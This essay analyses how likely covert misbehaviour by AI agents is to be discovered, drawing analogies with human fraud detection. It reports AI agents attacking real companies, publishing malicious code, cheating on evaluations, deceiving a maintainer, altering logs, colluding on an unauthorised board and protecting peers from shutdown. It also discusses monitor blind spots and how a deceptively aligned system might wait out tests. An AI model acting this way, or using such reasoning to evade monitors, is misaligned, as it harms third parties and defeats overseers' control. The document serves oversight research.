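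Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

In the worst of the four, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised the accounts were real. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so all had finished before anyone searched for them.

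Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents it found. New monitors that can block an action before it happens reliably caught this sort of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Walters and Sachdeva had a similar advantage, since the people checking on them relied on records the pair controlled.

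Järviniemi and colleagues list other incidents from 2026, including the intrusion into Hugging Face, in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real targets. They also cite a report by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found traces of early rogue agents on urlquery.net, a public site for checking web addresses. So outsiders can also discover such activity if it leaves traces in public places.

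### Cheating on tests

Milder misbehaviour is far more common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

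One attempt set off a security alert. AISI had misconfigured a test, making it impossible to solve, and the model kept trying until it went outside AISI's systems and tried to reach the software running the evaluation. Nothing leaked and AISI tightened its security, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less carefully built system.

AISI detected most of the cheating with another AI model, which read each run's reasoning and actions. Staff checked this monitor against examples they had found by hand, and treat its counts as minimums because it may miss some cases. When asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they had not mentioned the cheating in their written reasoning either.

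### Tens of millions of sessions

To estimate how common serious misbehaviour is, an overseer needs to know how many sessions were checked, including the uneventful ones. OpenAI released such figures in March 2026 for the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief Australia reports that an automated monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

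If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one session in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert, even counting the deliberate tests. The absence of alerts at the highest level is harder to interpret, because a rare event can fail to appear by chance.

Suppose each session independently has a probability p of containing a serious event, and the monitor catches every such event. As with the independent acts earlier, the chance of finding at least one reaches 95% after about 3/p sessions. By the same calculation, if N sessions contain no events, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/N, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

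Real monitors miss things. If a monitor catches only a share s of serious events, known as its sensitivity, it finds them at a rate of s·p, and the limit becomes

3/(s·N)

The table applies this to 10 million sessions without an event.

| Share of events the monitor catches | Upper limit on the rate | Events that could have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million sessions | 3 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 sessions | 30 |
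| 0% | None | Any number |

With 30 million sessions, the limits on the rate would be a third as high, but the last column would stay the same because it equals 3/s, which doesn't depend on N. Checking more sessions lets an overseer claim a lower rate of serious events, but only a more sensitive monitor reduces the number that may already have gone undetected. If the events fall into the monitor's blind spot, sessions without alerts provide no evidence about them, however many there are.

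So how much OpenAI's zero tells us depends on s, which nobody has measured for real scheming. OpenAI does offer one encouraging piece of evidence. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. But employees report what they happen to notice, and a scheming agent would presumably be harder to notice than a clumsy one. Even if employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught them all, by the rule of three it could still be missing up to a tenth of such cases.

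Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts may have missed incidents too. It found all four that Anthropic already knew about, but a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan, so the scan may be worse at finding others.

The assumption that sessions are independent is also doubtful, because sessions with the same model share whatever inclinations it has. If a model either is or isn't disposed to scheme, 10 million sessions with it may be closer to one observation than to 10 million, and the count has to start again with each new model. OpenAI's July report, published four months after its monitoring figures, described a new kind of failure in a model built for longer tasks.

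### Whose ends did the concealment serve?

An agent may break rules because it is too eager to finish its assigned task, or it may hide its actions to pursue its own goals. An overseer could discover the same forbidden act in both cases, but an agent pursuing its own goals would have reason to keep hiding after the task was done. All the well-documented cases here are examples of over-eagerness.

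| Case | Was it pursuing its assigned task? | What did it try to hide? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model's public contribution | Yes | Nothing reported |
| OpenAI model's search for private solutions | Yes | Its actions from an automated check, but not from the user |
| Mythos 5's malicious code in AISI's test | Yes | Its purpose from the maintainer |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes | Nothing, according to Anthropic |
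| Attempt to reach AISI's evaluation software | Yes | Nothing reported |

Only two of these involve known concealment, so most of them aren't covert activity in the strict sense. Mythos 5's attack in AISI's test clearly is, because the model tried to deceive the maintainer about code the maintainer was entitled to refuse. AISI says that nobody had told the model to deceive anyone and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

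Some misbehaviour happens in public, so nobody has to detect it. Anthropic (2026) describes how an agent known as MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a software maintainer to make him change his mind about rejecting its code.

The systems' stated reasons are weak evidence that they had no goals of their own. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they wrote. The models' actions are better evidence. In Anthropic's four incidents, they worked only on solving the exercise, for as long as 34 hours, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight.

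The lack of scheming in the record offers only limited reassurance, because the record includes only misbehaviour that was detected. An over-eager agent that is only trying to finish its task has little reason to keep its transcript clean, and OpenAI's model even told the user what it was doing. An agent pursuing its own goals would have strong reason to avoid leaving such traces. An overseer would expect to see these same cases if no scheming agents existed, or if a few existed and the monitors couldn't recognise them.

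## Which lessons from human fraud apply to an AI agent?

The record of AI misbehaviour is too short to estimate detection rates, so overseers have to rely on evidence from human fraud. Some patterns in human fraud depend on things an AI agent lacks, such as a salary, a career and a private life. Others depend on arithmetic or on who controls the records, and those should apply more easily to AI agents.

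### Informers

Tips from colleagues, customers and suppliers expose more frauds than anything else. AI agents increasingly work in teams, so other agents could report one that misbehaves. Developers can train them to do this, and unlike employees, they don't risk losing a job by reporting.

Some models reliably report a teammate's misconduct. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams where a scripted teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed nearly every test by reporting the facts to the person responsible. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, passed 38% of the tests.

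Noticing misconduct was harder than reporting it. In a larger version of one task, a teammate had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change. Two Claude models sometimes read only a few of the team's logs, missed the deletion, and made a claim about all of them. They never did this with one or four teammates, but did it in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. Two OpenAI models read all sixteen logs every time. In control runs, the flagship models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so the failure came from leaving logs unread.

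*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested seven models on coding tasks that no agent could complete honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. Each team had three copies of one model and a scripted fourth agent, which in some teams announced that it had cheated. When it did, two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87–97% of their final reports. The other five models mentioned it in 0–20%, though one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message and so had nothing to report. The Claude models never cheated, while the other five mostly did, so the two groups resemble bystanders and accomplices.

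Neither experiment shows whether an agent would report a copy of itself, because the wrongdoer in both followed a script. The closest real-world test is the intrusion into Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and that none did. If each agent had decided independently, the rule of three would put each agent's chance of alerting OpenAI below 0.25%.

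But these agents differed from typical bystanders. According to METR, those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. Their decisions were also not independent, because many were copies of the same model and may have shared a tendency to stay silent.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, which repeats experiments by Potter and colleagues, found that models sometimes inflated another agent's marks or broke instructions to save it from shutdown. Four models were also tested with a human colleague who faced dismissal, and they protected the human about as often, so the behaviour doesn't seem to come from special loyalty between AI systems.

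Training can change how often agents report misconduct without changing how often they refuse to take part, so an overseer who measures only refusals can miss a drop in reporting. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), at least 99% of agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report at every stage of training tested. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to less than 40%, then rose back to 68%.

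### Personal signs

Among the fraudsters ACFE studied, 84% showed behavioural warning signs, such as living beyond their means. These signs are useful because people can see them without access to the accounts. An AI agent has no salary, so the closest equivalent to unexplained wealth might be unexplained use of computing power, but that wouldn't reveal an agent that misbehaves in the course of its normal work.

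Overseers of an AI agent can, however, look at things that people keep hidden. UK AISI lists four in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*: a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works), its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other agents. It also concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode.

An agent's own words can contain warning signs. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, among the agents that cheated, 14% of those whose teammate had said everyone did it went on to call cheating normal practice, compared with 3% of those whose teammate had said nothing. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses an AI judge to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely an agent is to be breaking a rule. The judge's instructions list accepting another agent's reasons or claims of authority as one sign.

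Overseers can also measure how well such signs work. ACFE gives no figure for honest employees to compare with its 84%, but with AI agents, researchers can run the same check on honest and dishonest sessions. In *Truthgate* (2026), an AI judge that read the full record of coding sessions caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 other sessions, or 2.5%.

Even at that error rate, most alarms would be false when misconduct is rare. If one session in 10,000 involved misconduct, a million sessions would produce 100 correct alarms and about 25,000 false ones. An overseer could use the alarms to choose which sessions to investigate, but not as proof of misconduct.

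### Records

Fraud investigators work from whatever bank statements and invoices survive, but an AI developer can log everything an agent does and search the logs again when better tools are available. Suppose today's monitor catches 10% of some kind of misconduct, and next year's catches 60% of what the first one missed. Searching the old logs again would raise the share discovered from 10% to 64%. Misconduct that today's monitor misses may therefore still be discovered later, although it may already have done harm by then.

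Reading the logs is expensive. The investigators METR sent to OpenAI worked through about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in six days on site. They used roughly $400,000 of AI processing, or about $300 per transcript, although some of that went on the messages and on experiments. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

A full log is also only useful if the agent can't change it, just as accounts were of little use when an embezzler controlled them. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though all the changes it saw were small. But *Truthgate*'s software kept its record where the agent couldn't change it.

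An overseer can't assume that an agent's own account of its work will reveal misbehaviour, because some models' reports reveal more than others'. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the rules they had broken. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied after 12 of 20 violations, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so after none of 10. In *Truthgate*, the judge could identify all 55 cheats from the final reports alone.

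### Copies of one model

Catching one dishonest bookkeeper reveals little about the bookkeeper at another firm, but copies of one AI model are much more alike than two people are. In four of the seven models that Ozer and colleagues tested, either nearly every copy cheated or none did. An overseer who catches one copy of such a model cheating can expect that the other copies cheated in the same situation, and can search their logs for it. One detection therefore helps expose others far more than it does among people.

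The inference may not extend to other situations. *CheatBench* (2026) measured cheating by nine agents and found that an agent that rarely cheats in one category of task can cheat often in another.

The similarity also causes a problem when the monitor is an AI model, because it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

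p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do.

Choosing a monitor from a different developer's family of models helped very little. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the models' activations another way, that share rose slightly. A more accurate monitor would help more. In the example above, halving the monitor's error rate to 10% lowers the share to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

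These were factual claims rather than acts of misconduct, so the numbers may differ for real monitoring. The problem may also grow as models become more capable, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

A model that checks its own work has a further bias. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions. The models tended to be more lenient when the action appeared earlier in the same conversation as their own work. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code did not have this effect. A monitor that starts in a fresh conversation is therefore safer than an agent reviewing itself, and largely avoids this bias even if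 both are the same model.

### Speed

An AI agent can do far more in a month than a bookkeeper. On the evening of 8 July, the first message appeared on the board that the Hugging Face attackers used. METR found that within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000. A weekly review could have come only after the activity had ended.

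Which lessons apply to an AI agent depends on whether the risk of discovery grows with the number of acts or with the time elapsed. Suppose a bookkeeper makes one false entry a day and an agent commits 1,000 unauthorised acts a day. If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of recognising each act, it catches both after 1,000 acts on average, which takes the bookkeeper nearly three years and the agent one day. If the only check is a monthly audit that always finds the problem, the bookkeeper makes about 15 false entries before the next audit and the agent commits about 15,000 unauthorised acts.

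Many of the ways people discover fraud depend on how much time passes. Auditors come once a year, employees go on holiday, and a colleague may take months to become suspicious. These checks belong to the baseline hazard h₀, so they would contain a fast agent much less well than an embezzler. The durations of human frauds also don't apply directly to AI agents, because they reflect both this baseline risk and the risk that grows with the amount of covert activity.

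### Growth

Embezzlers often take more as they grow confident, and a Ponzi scheme has to expand to pay its investors. Neither reason for growth clearly applies to an AI agent. It owes nobody a return, and in the well-documented cases the agents were trying to finish a task, which gives them a reason to stop once it is done.

Misbehaviour can still spread between agents. Ozer and colleagues found that 78% of DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated when their scripted teammate stayed silent, 98% when the teammate said it had cheated, and 45% when it said it had reported the problem honestly. The teammate's message had much less effect on most of the other models, in several cases because the model already cheated every time or not at all. The agents seldom spread cheating on their own, since only 60 of 1,260 posted anything in the team chat.

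The Hugging Face attack grew from a few agents to about 700. METR found that more than 90% of the agents already established on the board quickly joined in. They thought the attack would help the group cheat, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI also launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, which supplied new recruits. Activity dropped on 12 July, when many runs ended for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. The number of running agents seems to have limited the attack's growth at least as much as discovery did.

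There is also some evidence that AI misbehaviour is easier to detect when it is larger. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents that carry out research, only 0.4% of the cheats rated 10 out of 10 for effectiveness got past the evaluator. The effect of size is much clearer here than in any of the fraud surveys, perhaps because one evaluator judged all the work and an implausibly good result stands out.

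The same work models an agent that chooses the size of its cheat, r, to maximise r − λφ(r), where φ(r) is the chance of detection and λ is how heavily detection counts against the agent. A larger λ leads to smaller cheats, provided that φ rises ever more steeply with size, much as Ma and colleagues assumed for insider trading. Average effectiveness fell from 8.24 to 6.15 over successive rounds, but the set of surviving cheats also changed, so the fall doesn't show that agents were choosing smaller ones.

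### Deterrence

In Becker's model, offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance of a fine. An AI agent has no money to lose, but it may want to be deployed. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) formally models an overseer who can test an agent and refuse to deploy it, but cannot punish it.

In the model, an agent chooses between a good action and a bad one in each of N tests, and again in real use if the overseer deploys it. A misaligned agent that is deployed gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If it isn't deployed, it gets nothing. A misaligned agent that can recognise tests will choose the good action in all of them and the bad one once deployed, so the tests can't distinguish it from an aligned agent.

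Now suppose that the overseer erases the agent's memory after each episode and makes the tests look exactly like real use. The agent has to choose the good action with the same probability p every time. If the overseer deploys only agents that behave well in every test, a misaligned agent can expect

pᴺ·[(1 − p)·R − p]

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the bracket is its expected gain once deployed. The best choice for the agent is

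p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

If R is 9, a misaligned agent passes a single test 45% of the time, ten tests 13% of the time, and 100 tests about once in 100,000. More tests raise p, the chance that it chooses the good action in each one, but p never reaches 90%, because above that level the agent would expect to lose from being deployed. A misaligned agent that passes ten tests would still choose the good action 82% of the time in real use, because it can't tell real use from a test.

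Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will expose an agent even if it has some clues about whether it is being tested, as long as every clue it might see in real use also has some chance of appearing in a test. The overseer can vary the number of tests at random instead of erasing the agent's memory, but this works only if the overseer commits to the plan in advance. Otherwise the agent can behave well until the last possible episode, which it knows must be real, and the overseer learns nothing from the tests.

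These lessons assume an agent that weighs its chances of being caught, and the evidence that current models do so is mixed. In *Truthgate*, a notice that an AI reviewer would read the whole session cut the number of tasks on which Anthropic's Sonnet model cheated from 22 to 8 out of 60. The notice may have deterred the model, or it may have worked as an instruction not to cheat. *CheatBench* found that reminders such as "Don't cheat!", which don't mention detection, can also reduce cheating substantially. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the stated odds of detection while keeping the instructions the same.

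Other results count against deterrence. In *CheatBench*, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than others. When Ozer and colleagues told agents that a human auditor read the team chat, the share that broke the rule against discussing their tasks rose from 3% to 6%. Most posts pointed out the faulty test, so some agents may have been trying to reach the auditor. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept breaking the rules. It had been instructed to create conflict and treated each report against it as more conflict.

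Penalties may also change how an agent misbehaves instead of how much. In the mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), penalising detected cheating during training can favour concealed cheating unless the agent gets a large enough reward for honestly reporting that a task is impossible.

The table sets out how each regularity is likely to change when the wrongdoer is an AI agent.

| Regularity in human fraud | For AI agents | Main reason |
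|---|---|---|
| Informers expose more frauds than any other source | Likely to weaken | Some models report reliably, but copies may all stay silent together |
| Most wrongdoers show personal warning signs | Likely to weaken | Agents have no private life, and signs in their text are only a partial replacement |
| Records outside the wrongdoer's control expose fraud | Likely to strengthen | Overseers can log everything and search it again with better tools |
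| One discovery leads to others | Likely to strengthen | Copies of a model often behave alike in the same situation |
| A second checker catches what the first missed | Likely to weaken | AI monitors share some of one another's errors |
| Every further act adds to the risk | Likely to hold | The arithmetic is the same if a monitor checks each act |
| Periodic checks limit the harm | Likely to weaken | Agents can do far more between checks |
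| Schemes tend to grow | Unknown | Nothing forces growth, but misbehaviour can spread between agents |
| Higher odds of discovery deter | Unknown | Warnings reduce cheating in some models, perhaps only as instructions |

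## How far could covert AI activity grow before discovery?

These regularities show which numbers go into an estimate, mainly how many sessions the agents run, how often a session contains a covert act, and how likely overseers are to discover each act. They don't give a detection rate for AI agents. Nobody has measured the last two numbers for real covert activity, so the values below are invented, but they can still show which unknown matters most.

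### A worked estimate

Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions a month and one session in 100,000 contains a covert act, for a total of 100 covert acts a month. If each act has an independent 1% chance of discovery, overseers have about a 63% chance of discovering at least one in the first month. On average, the first discovery comes after 100 acts. The table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten.

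| Change | Chance of discovery in the first month | Average time to discovery | Average number of acts by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 1 month | 100 |
| Ten times as many sessions | over 99.9% | 3 days | 100 |
| A tenth as many sessions | 10% | 10 months | 100 |
| Covert acts ten times as common | over 99.9% | 3 days | 100 |
| Covert acts a tenth as common | 10% | 10 months | 100 |
| 10% chance of discovery per act | over 99.9% | 3 days | 10 |
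| 0.1% chance of discovery per act | 10% | 10 months | 1,000 |

All three inputs have almost the same effect on the odds of discovery in the first month, because those odds depend on their product. But only the chance of discovery per act changes how much covert activity happens before discovery, because a larger fleet, or one that misbehaves more often, just reaches its hundredth act sooner.

The chance of discovery per act is therefore the most important of the three, and overseers know little about it. An overseer who thinks this chance is equally likely to be 10%, 1% or 0.1% should expect 370 acts before discovery on average, and the 0.1% case accounts for nine-tenths of that average. So ruling out very low values, for example by planting harmless test acts, is more useful than confirming high ones.

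### The ceiling from a blind spot

The table assumes that the checks can recognise this kind of act. There may be some chance that they can't, in which case they would miss every such act.

| Covert acts | No blind spot | 20% chance of a blind spot | 50% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 51% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 80% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 80% | 50% |

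If there is a 20% chance that the checks have a blind spot, the odds of discovery cannot exceed 80%. After 1,000 acts, making the existing checks ten times as sensitive would barely raise those odds, but halving the chance of a blind spot would raise them from 80% to 90%.

A monitoring gap that covers only some of the acts is much less serious. If a random fifth of the acts happen where nobody is monitoring, the average chance of discovery per act falls from 1% to 0.8%. Discovery then takes 125 acts on average instead of 100, and the overall chance of discovery still rises towards 100% as the acts accumulate.

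Large gaps do occur. Anthropic left its filters against biological weapons off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, reports that the gap lasted eleven months. The unfiltered exchanges were conversations with people rather than covert acts by agents, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that they raised the real-world risk. But its previous risk report hadn't considered those platforms at all, so no amount of monitoring elsewhere would have revealed the problem. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that there is now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The company also changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

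### How many acts does a harm need?

Whether overseers would discover the activity before it did serious damage depends on how many acts the damage requires. The table gives the chance that an agent completes all of those acts undiscovered, if there is no blind spot.

| Acts needed | 0.1% chance of discovery per act | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
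| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |

An AI can leak a confidential file in one act. If a check caught one in ten such acts, nine in ten leaks would still succeed, however many sessions the company monitored. Distorting a large research programme might take 1,000 small acts, so a check that caught only one in a hundred of them would almost certainly expose the distortion before it was complete.

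A steady diversion of resources can be detected from the accumulated loss. Suppose a company's daily use of computing varies by about 1,000 chip-hours around a known average, and an agent needs 100,000 chip-hours for some unauthorised purpose. As with the café's takings, assume that the owner notices once the missing amount reaches three times the random variation in total use over the same period. An agent that tried to collect the 100,000 chip-hours in less than about three years would then be noticed before it finished. If the company made its legitimate use half as variable, the agent would have to spread the diversion over about twelve years to avoid notice. But the average is hard to know when the company's use of computing is growing quickly.

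So overseers get more chances to notice covert activity as it grows. This helps against diversions and harms that need many acts, because the harm isn't complete until much of the activity has taken place. It hardly helps against a harm that needs only one act.

Anthropic (2025) made a similar distinction in its first assessment of sabotage by its own models, which covered Claude Opus 4, then one of its most capable. It found strong reassurance against harms that would require extended, reliable work without detection, but less against one-off actions. It was least able to rule out the model deliberately leaking the company's secrets, although it also considered this the furthest removed from catastrophe.

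Harms that take only one successful act are easier to prevent if agents usually fail at them. Suppose an agent keeps attempting such an act until it succeeds or overseers stop it, and overseers stop it the first time they discover a failed attempt. If they discover half of failed attempts, an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt eventually succeeds 18% of the time. An agent with a 50% chance per attempt succeeds 67% of the time, and one with a 90% chance succeeds 95% of the time. Overseers therefore get less warning as agents become more competent, even if monitoring stays as good.

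### The delay before an effective response

Covert activity can continue after someone discovers it, as Crundwell's thefts did for six months. If agents commit a acts a day, the chance of discovery per act is p, and an effective response takes D days, the expected number of acts is

1/p + a·D

The table keeps p at 1% and varies the other two.

| Covert acts per month | Average before discovery | Added by a one-day response | Added by a 30-day response |
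|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 33 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 333 | 10,000 |

When activity is slow, better detection and a faster response prevent about the same number of acts. At 100 acts a month with a 30-day response, raising p to 10% prevents 90 acts, and cutting the response to one day prevents 97. At 10,000 acts a month, raising p still prevents only 90, while the faster response prevents nearly 9,700. A delay allows even more acts if the activity is growing. If the total doubled every day, it would grow from 100 acts to 800 during a three-day delay.

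Real response times vary widely. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert about Mythos 5. Fixing the causes of an incident takes longer than stopping it. Anthropic reported its first three incidents on 30 July 2026, and on 31 August described changes it had made over the previous month. Until it made those changes, other agents could have done the same thing.

A response also has to reach every copy involved. Closing one session would have done little to stop the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part.

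### The case for early discovery

Anthropic has made the most detailed argument that overseers would catch repeated misbehaviour early. Its 2025 assessment rested partly on the fact that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. Anthropic expected that if the model attempted sabotage, it would "fail visibly often enough for us to notice a general tendency".

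Tests supported this view. In one, called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, researchers asked Opus 4 to do poor research on purpose. It generally either sabotaged the work obviously enough to be caught or did the job adequately.

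Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extends the argument to more capable models. For reversible harms, the argument has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of those would be visible to a monitor, the monitor would probably catch at least one, and the company would probably then prevent serious harm. In the worked estimate's terms, these steps assume many acts, no complete blind spot, a reasonable chance of discovery per act and a short delay. Anthropic gives no figures, but if each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold about two-thirds of the time.

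Agents that started small, as the embezzlers did, would also have done little damage if they were discovered early. The AI cases of 2026 were discovered before they had caused much known damage, and developers could use them to build new tests and monitors.

METR's findings give this side qualified support. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information from the companies about how they monitored those models. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

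The argument from incompetence is already much weaker. Opus 4 struggled after tens of minutes, whereas the models in Anthropic's four hacking incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also judged itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model had a pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about.

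### The case that a capable system would wait

A system that expects to be caught has a reason to do nothing wrong until being caught no longer matters. The covert acts that the first argument relies on would then never happen. In the worked estimate, the agents would run any number of sessions without a covert act, and the first one might be the harmful one.

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, calls a system deceptively aligned if it is malign and pretends to be benign. Its example is an engineering assistant that avoids suggesting anything catastrophic during training but looks for chances to do so when the harm would be real. The center thinks a sufficiently advanced system might keep up the pretence even while testers deliberately searched for inputs that made it misbehave.

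It doesn't conclude that such a system would be undetectable, because even a system that is extremely good at recognising tests would probably make a mistake occasionally. But the mistake could be very hard to find. If the system slipped once in a trillion inputs, a billion tests would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to estimate the probability of failure without observing one. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 features inside the model to be active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing. To estimate the probability for a real model, researchers would start with a mathematical description of the likely inputs and calculate, layer by layer, how the model's internal activity would be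 distributed. They would then get the probability of catastrophe from the distribution at the last layer.

The estimate wouldn't need to be precise, because an honest system is very unlikely to take a complex catastrophic action by accident. A deceptive system should be far more likely to take one, even if the probability is still tiny. But in the center's experiments, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, a standard technique that tests the most likely failures more often and then corrects for the extra testing.

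The assumption of independence is also least reliable in the cases that matter most. If a single decision to cause harm switched on all 20 features together, the true probability could be as high as one in a hundred, rather than the 10⁻⁴⁰ that independence implies. A useful method would have to detect that common cause.

### A race between oversight and capability

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a mathematical model in which overseers usually get some warning but may not be able to interpret it. The model divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into cooperative work, which tends to produce systems that support oversight, and uncooperative work, which tends to produce systems that resist it. Some cooperative work produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Overseers find and correct part of the uncooperative work, but new ways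 of failing keep appearing as AI does more.

Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk. That share would fall to just under 10% if leakage were half as common, if uncooperative systems were about 30% worse at reproducing their traits, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective.

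When control fails in EleutherAI's model, it usually fails gradually. In the median failing case, uncooperative work passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much to AI development as people do. In the fastest cases, this takes about five months. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, because uncooperative systems weaken oversight without eliminating it. However, every good outcome in the model has a bad one that looks almost the same to overseers.

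These figures depend heavily on assumptions. EleutherAI treats all misbehaviour as though it tended to reproduce itself in later systems, which it says isn't true today. If only a fraction of it does, the uncooperative share stays small. The failure is also gradual partly because the model includes no agent that behaves perfectly until a chosen moment. The model therefore can't settle the dispute about waiting, but it shows that overseers could receive a warning and still lose control.

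### What would separate the two views

Re-auditing old models can reveal how much earlier checks missed. EleutherAI predicted that newer audits would find more misbehaviour in the same model, and found support for this in Anthropic's published test results. This is evidence that audits done when a model is new miss a good deal, but it doesn't show that the models were hiding it. Finding deliberate concealment that older audits had missed would be much stronger evidence for the second view. The first view would gain support if newer audits eventually stopped finding anything new in old models.

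After a serious incident, overseers can run another test by searching the logs from the preceding months for smaller covert acts by the same model. Clumsy earlier attempts would suggest that repetition gets models caught. If the act was sophisticated and the search finds nothing earlier, that would suggest the model had waited or had acted where overseers could not see it.

It would also help to know whether failed attempts become rarer or just less visible as models improve. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing. It didn't believe that the model had coherent dangerous goals or was deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. These cases show that overseers still detect some concealment, but not what share of it they detect.

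The evidence from 2026 fits the first view better, although it would not include a system that was still waiting to act. The first view is also much stronger for harms that require many acts than for those that require only one.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents.

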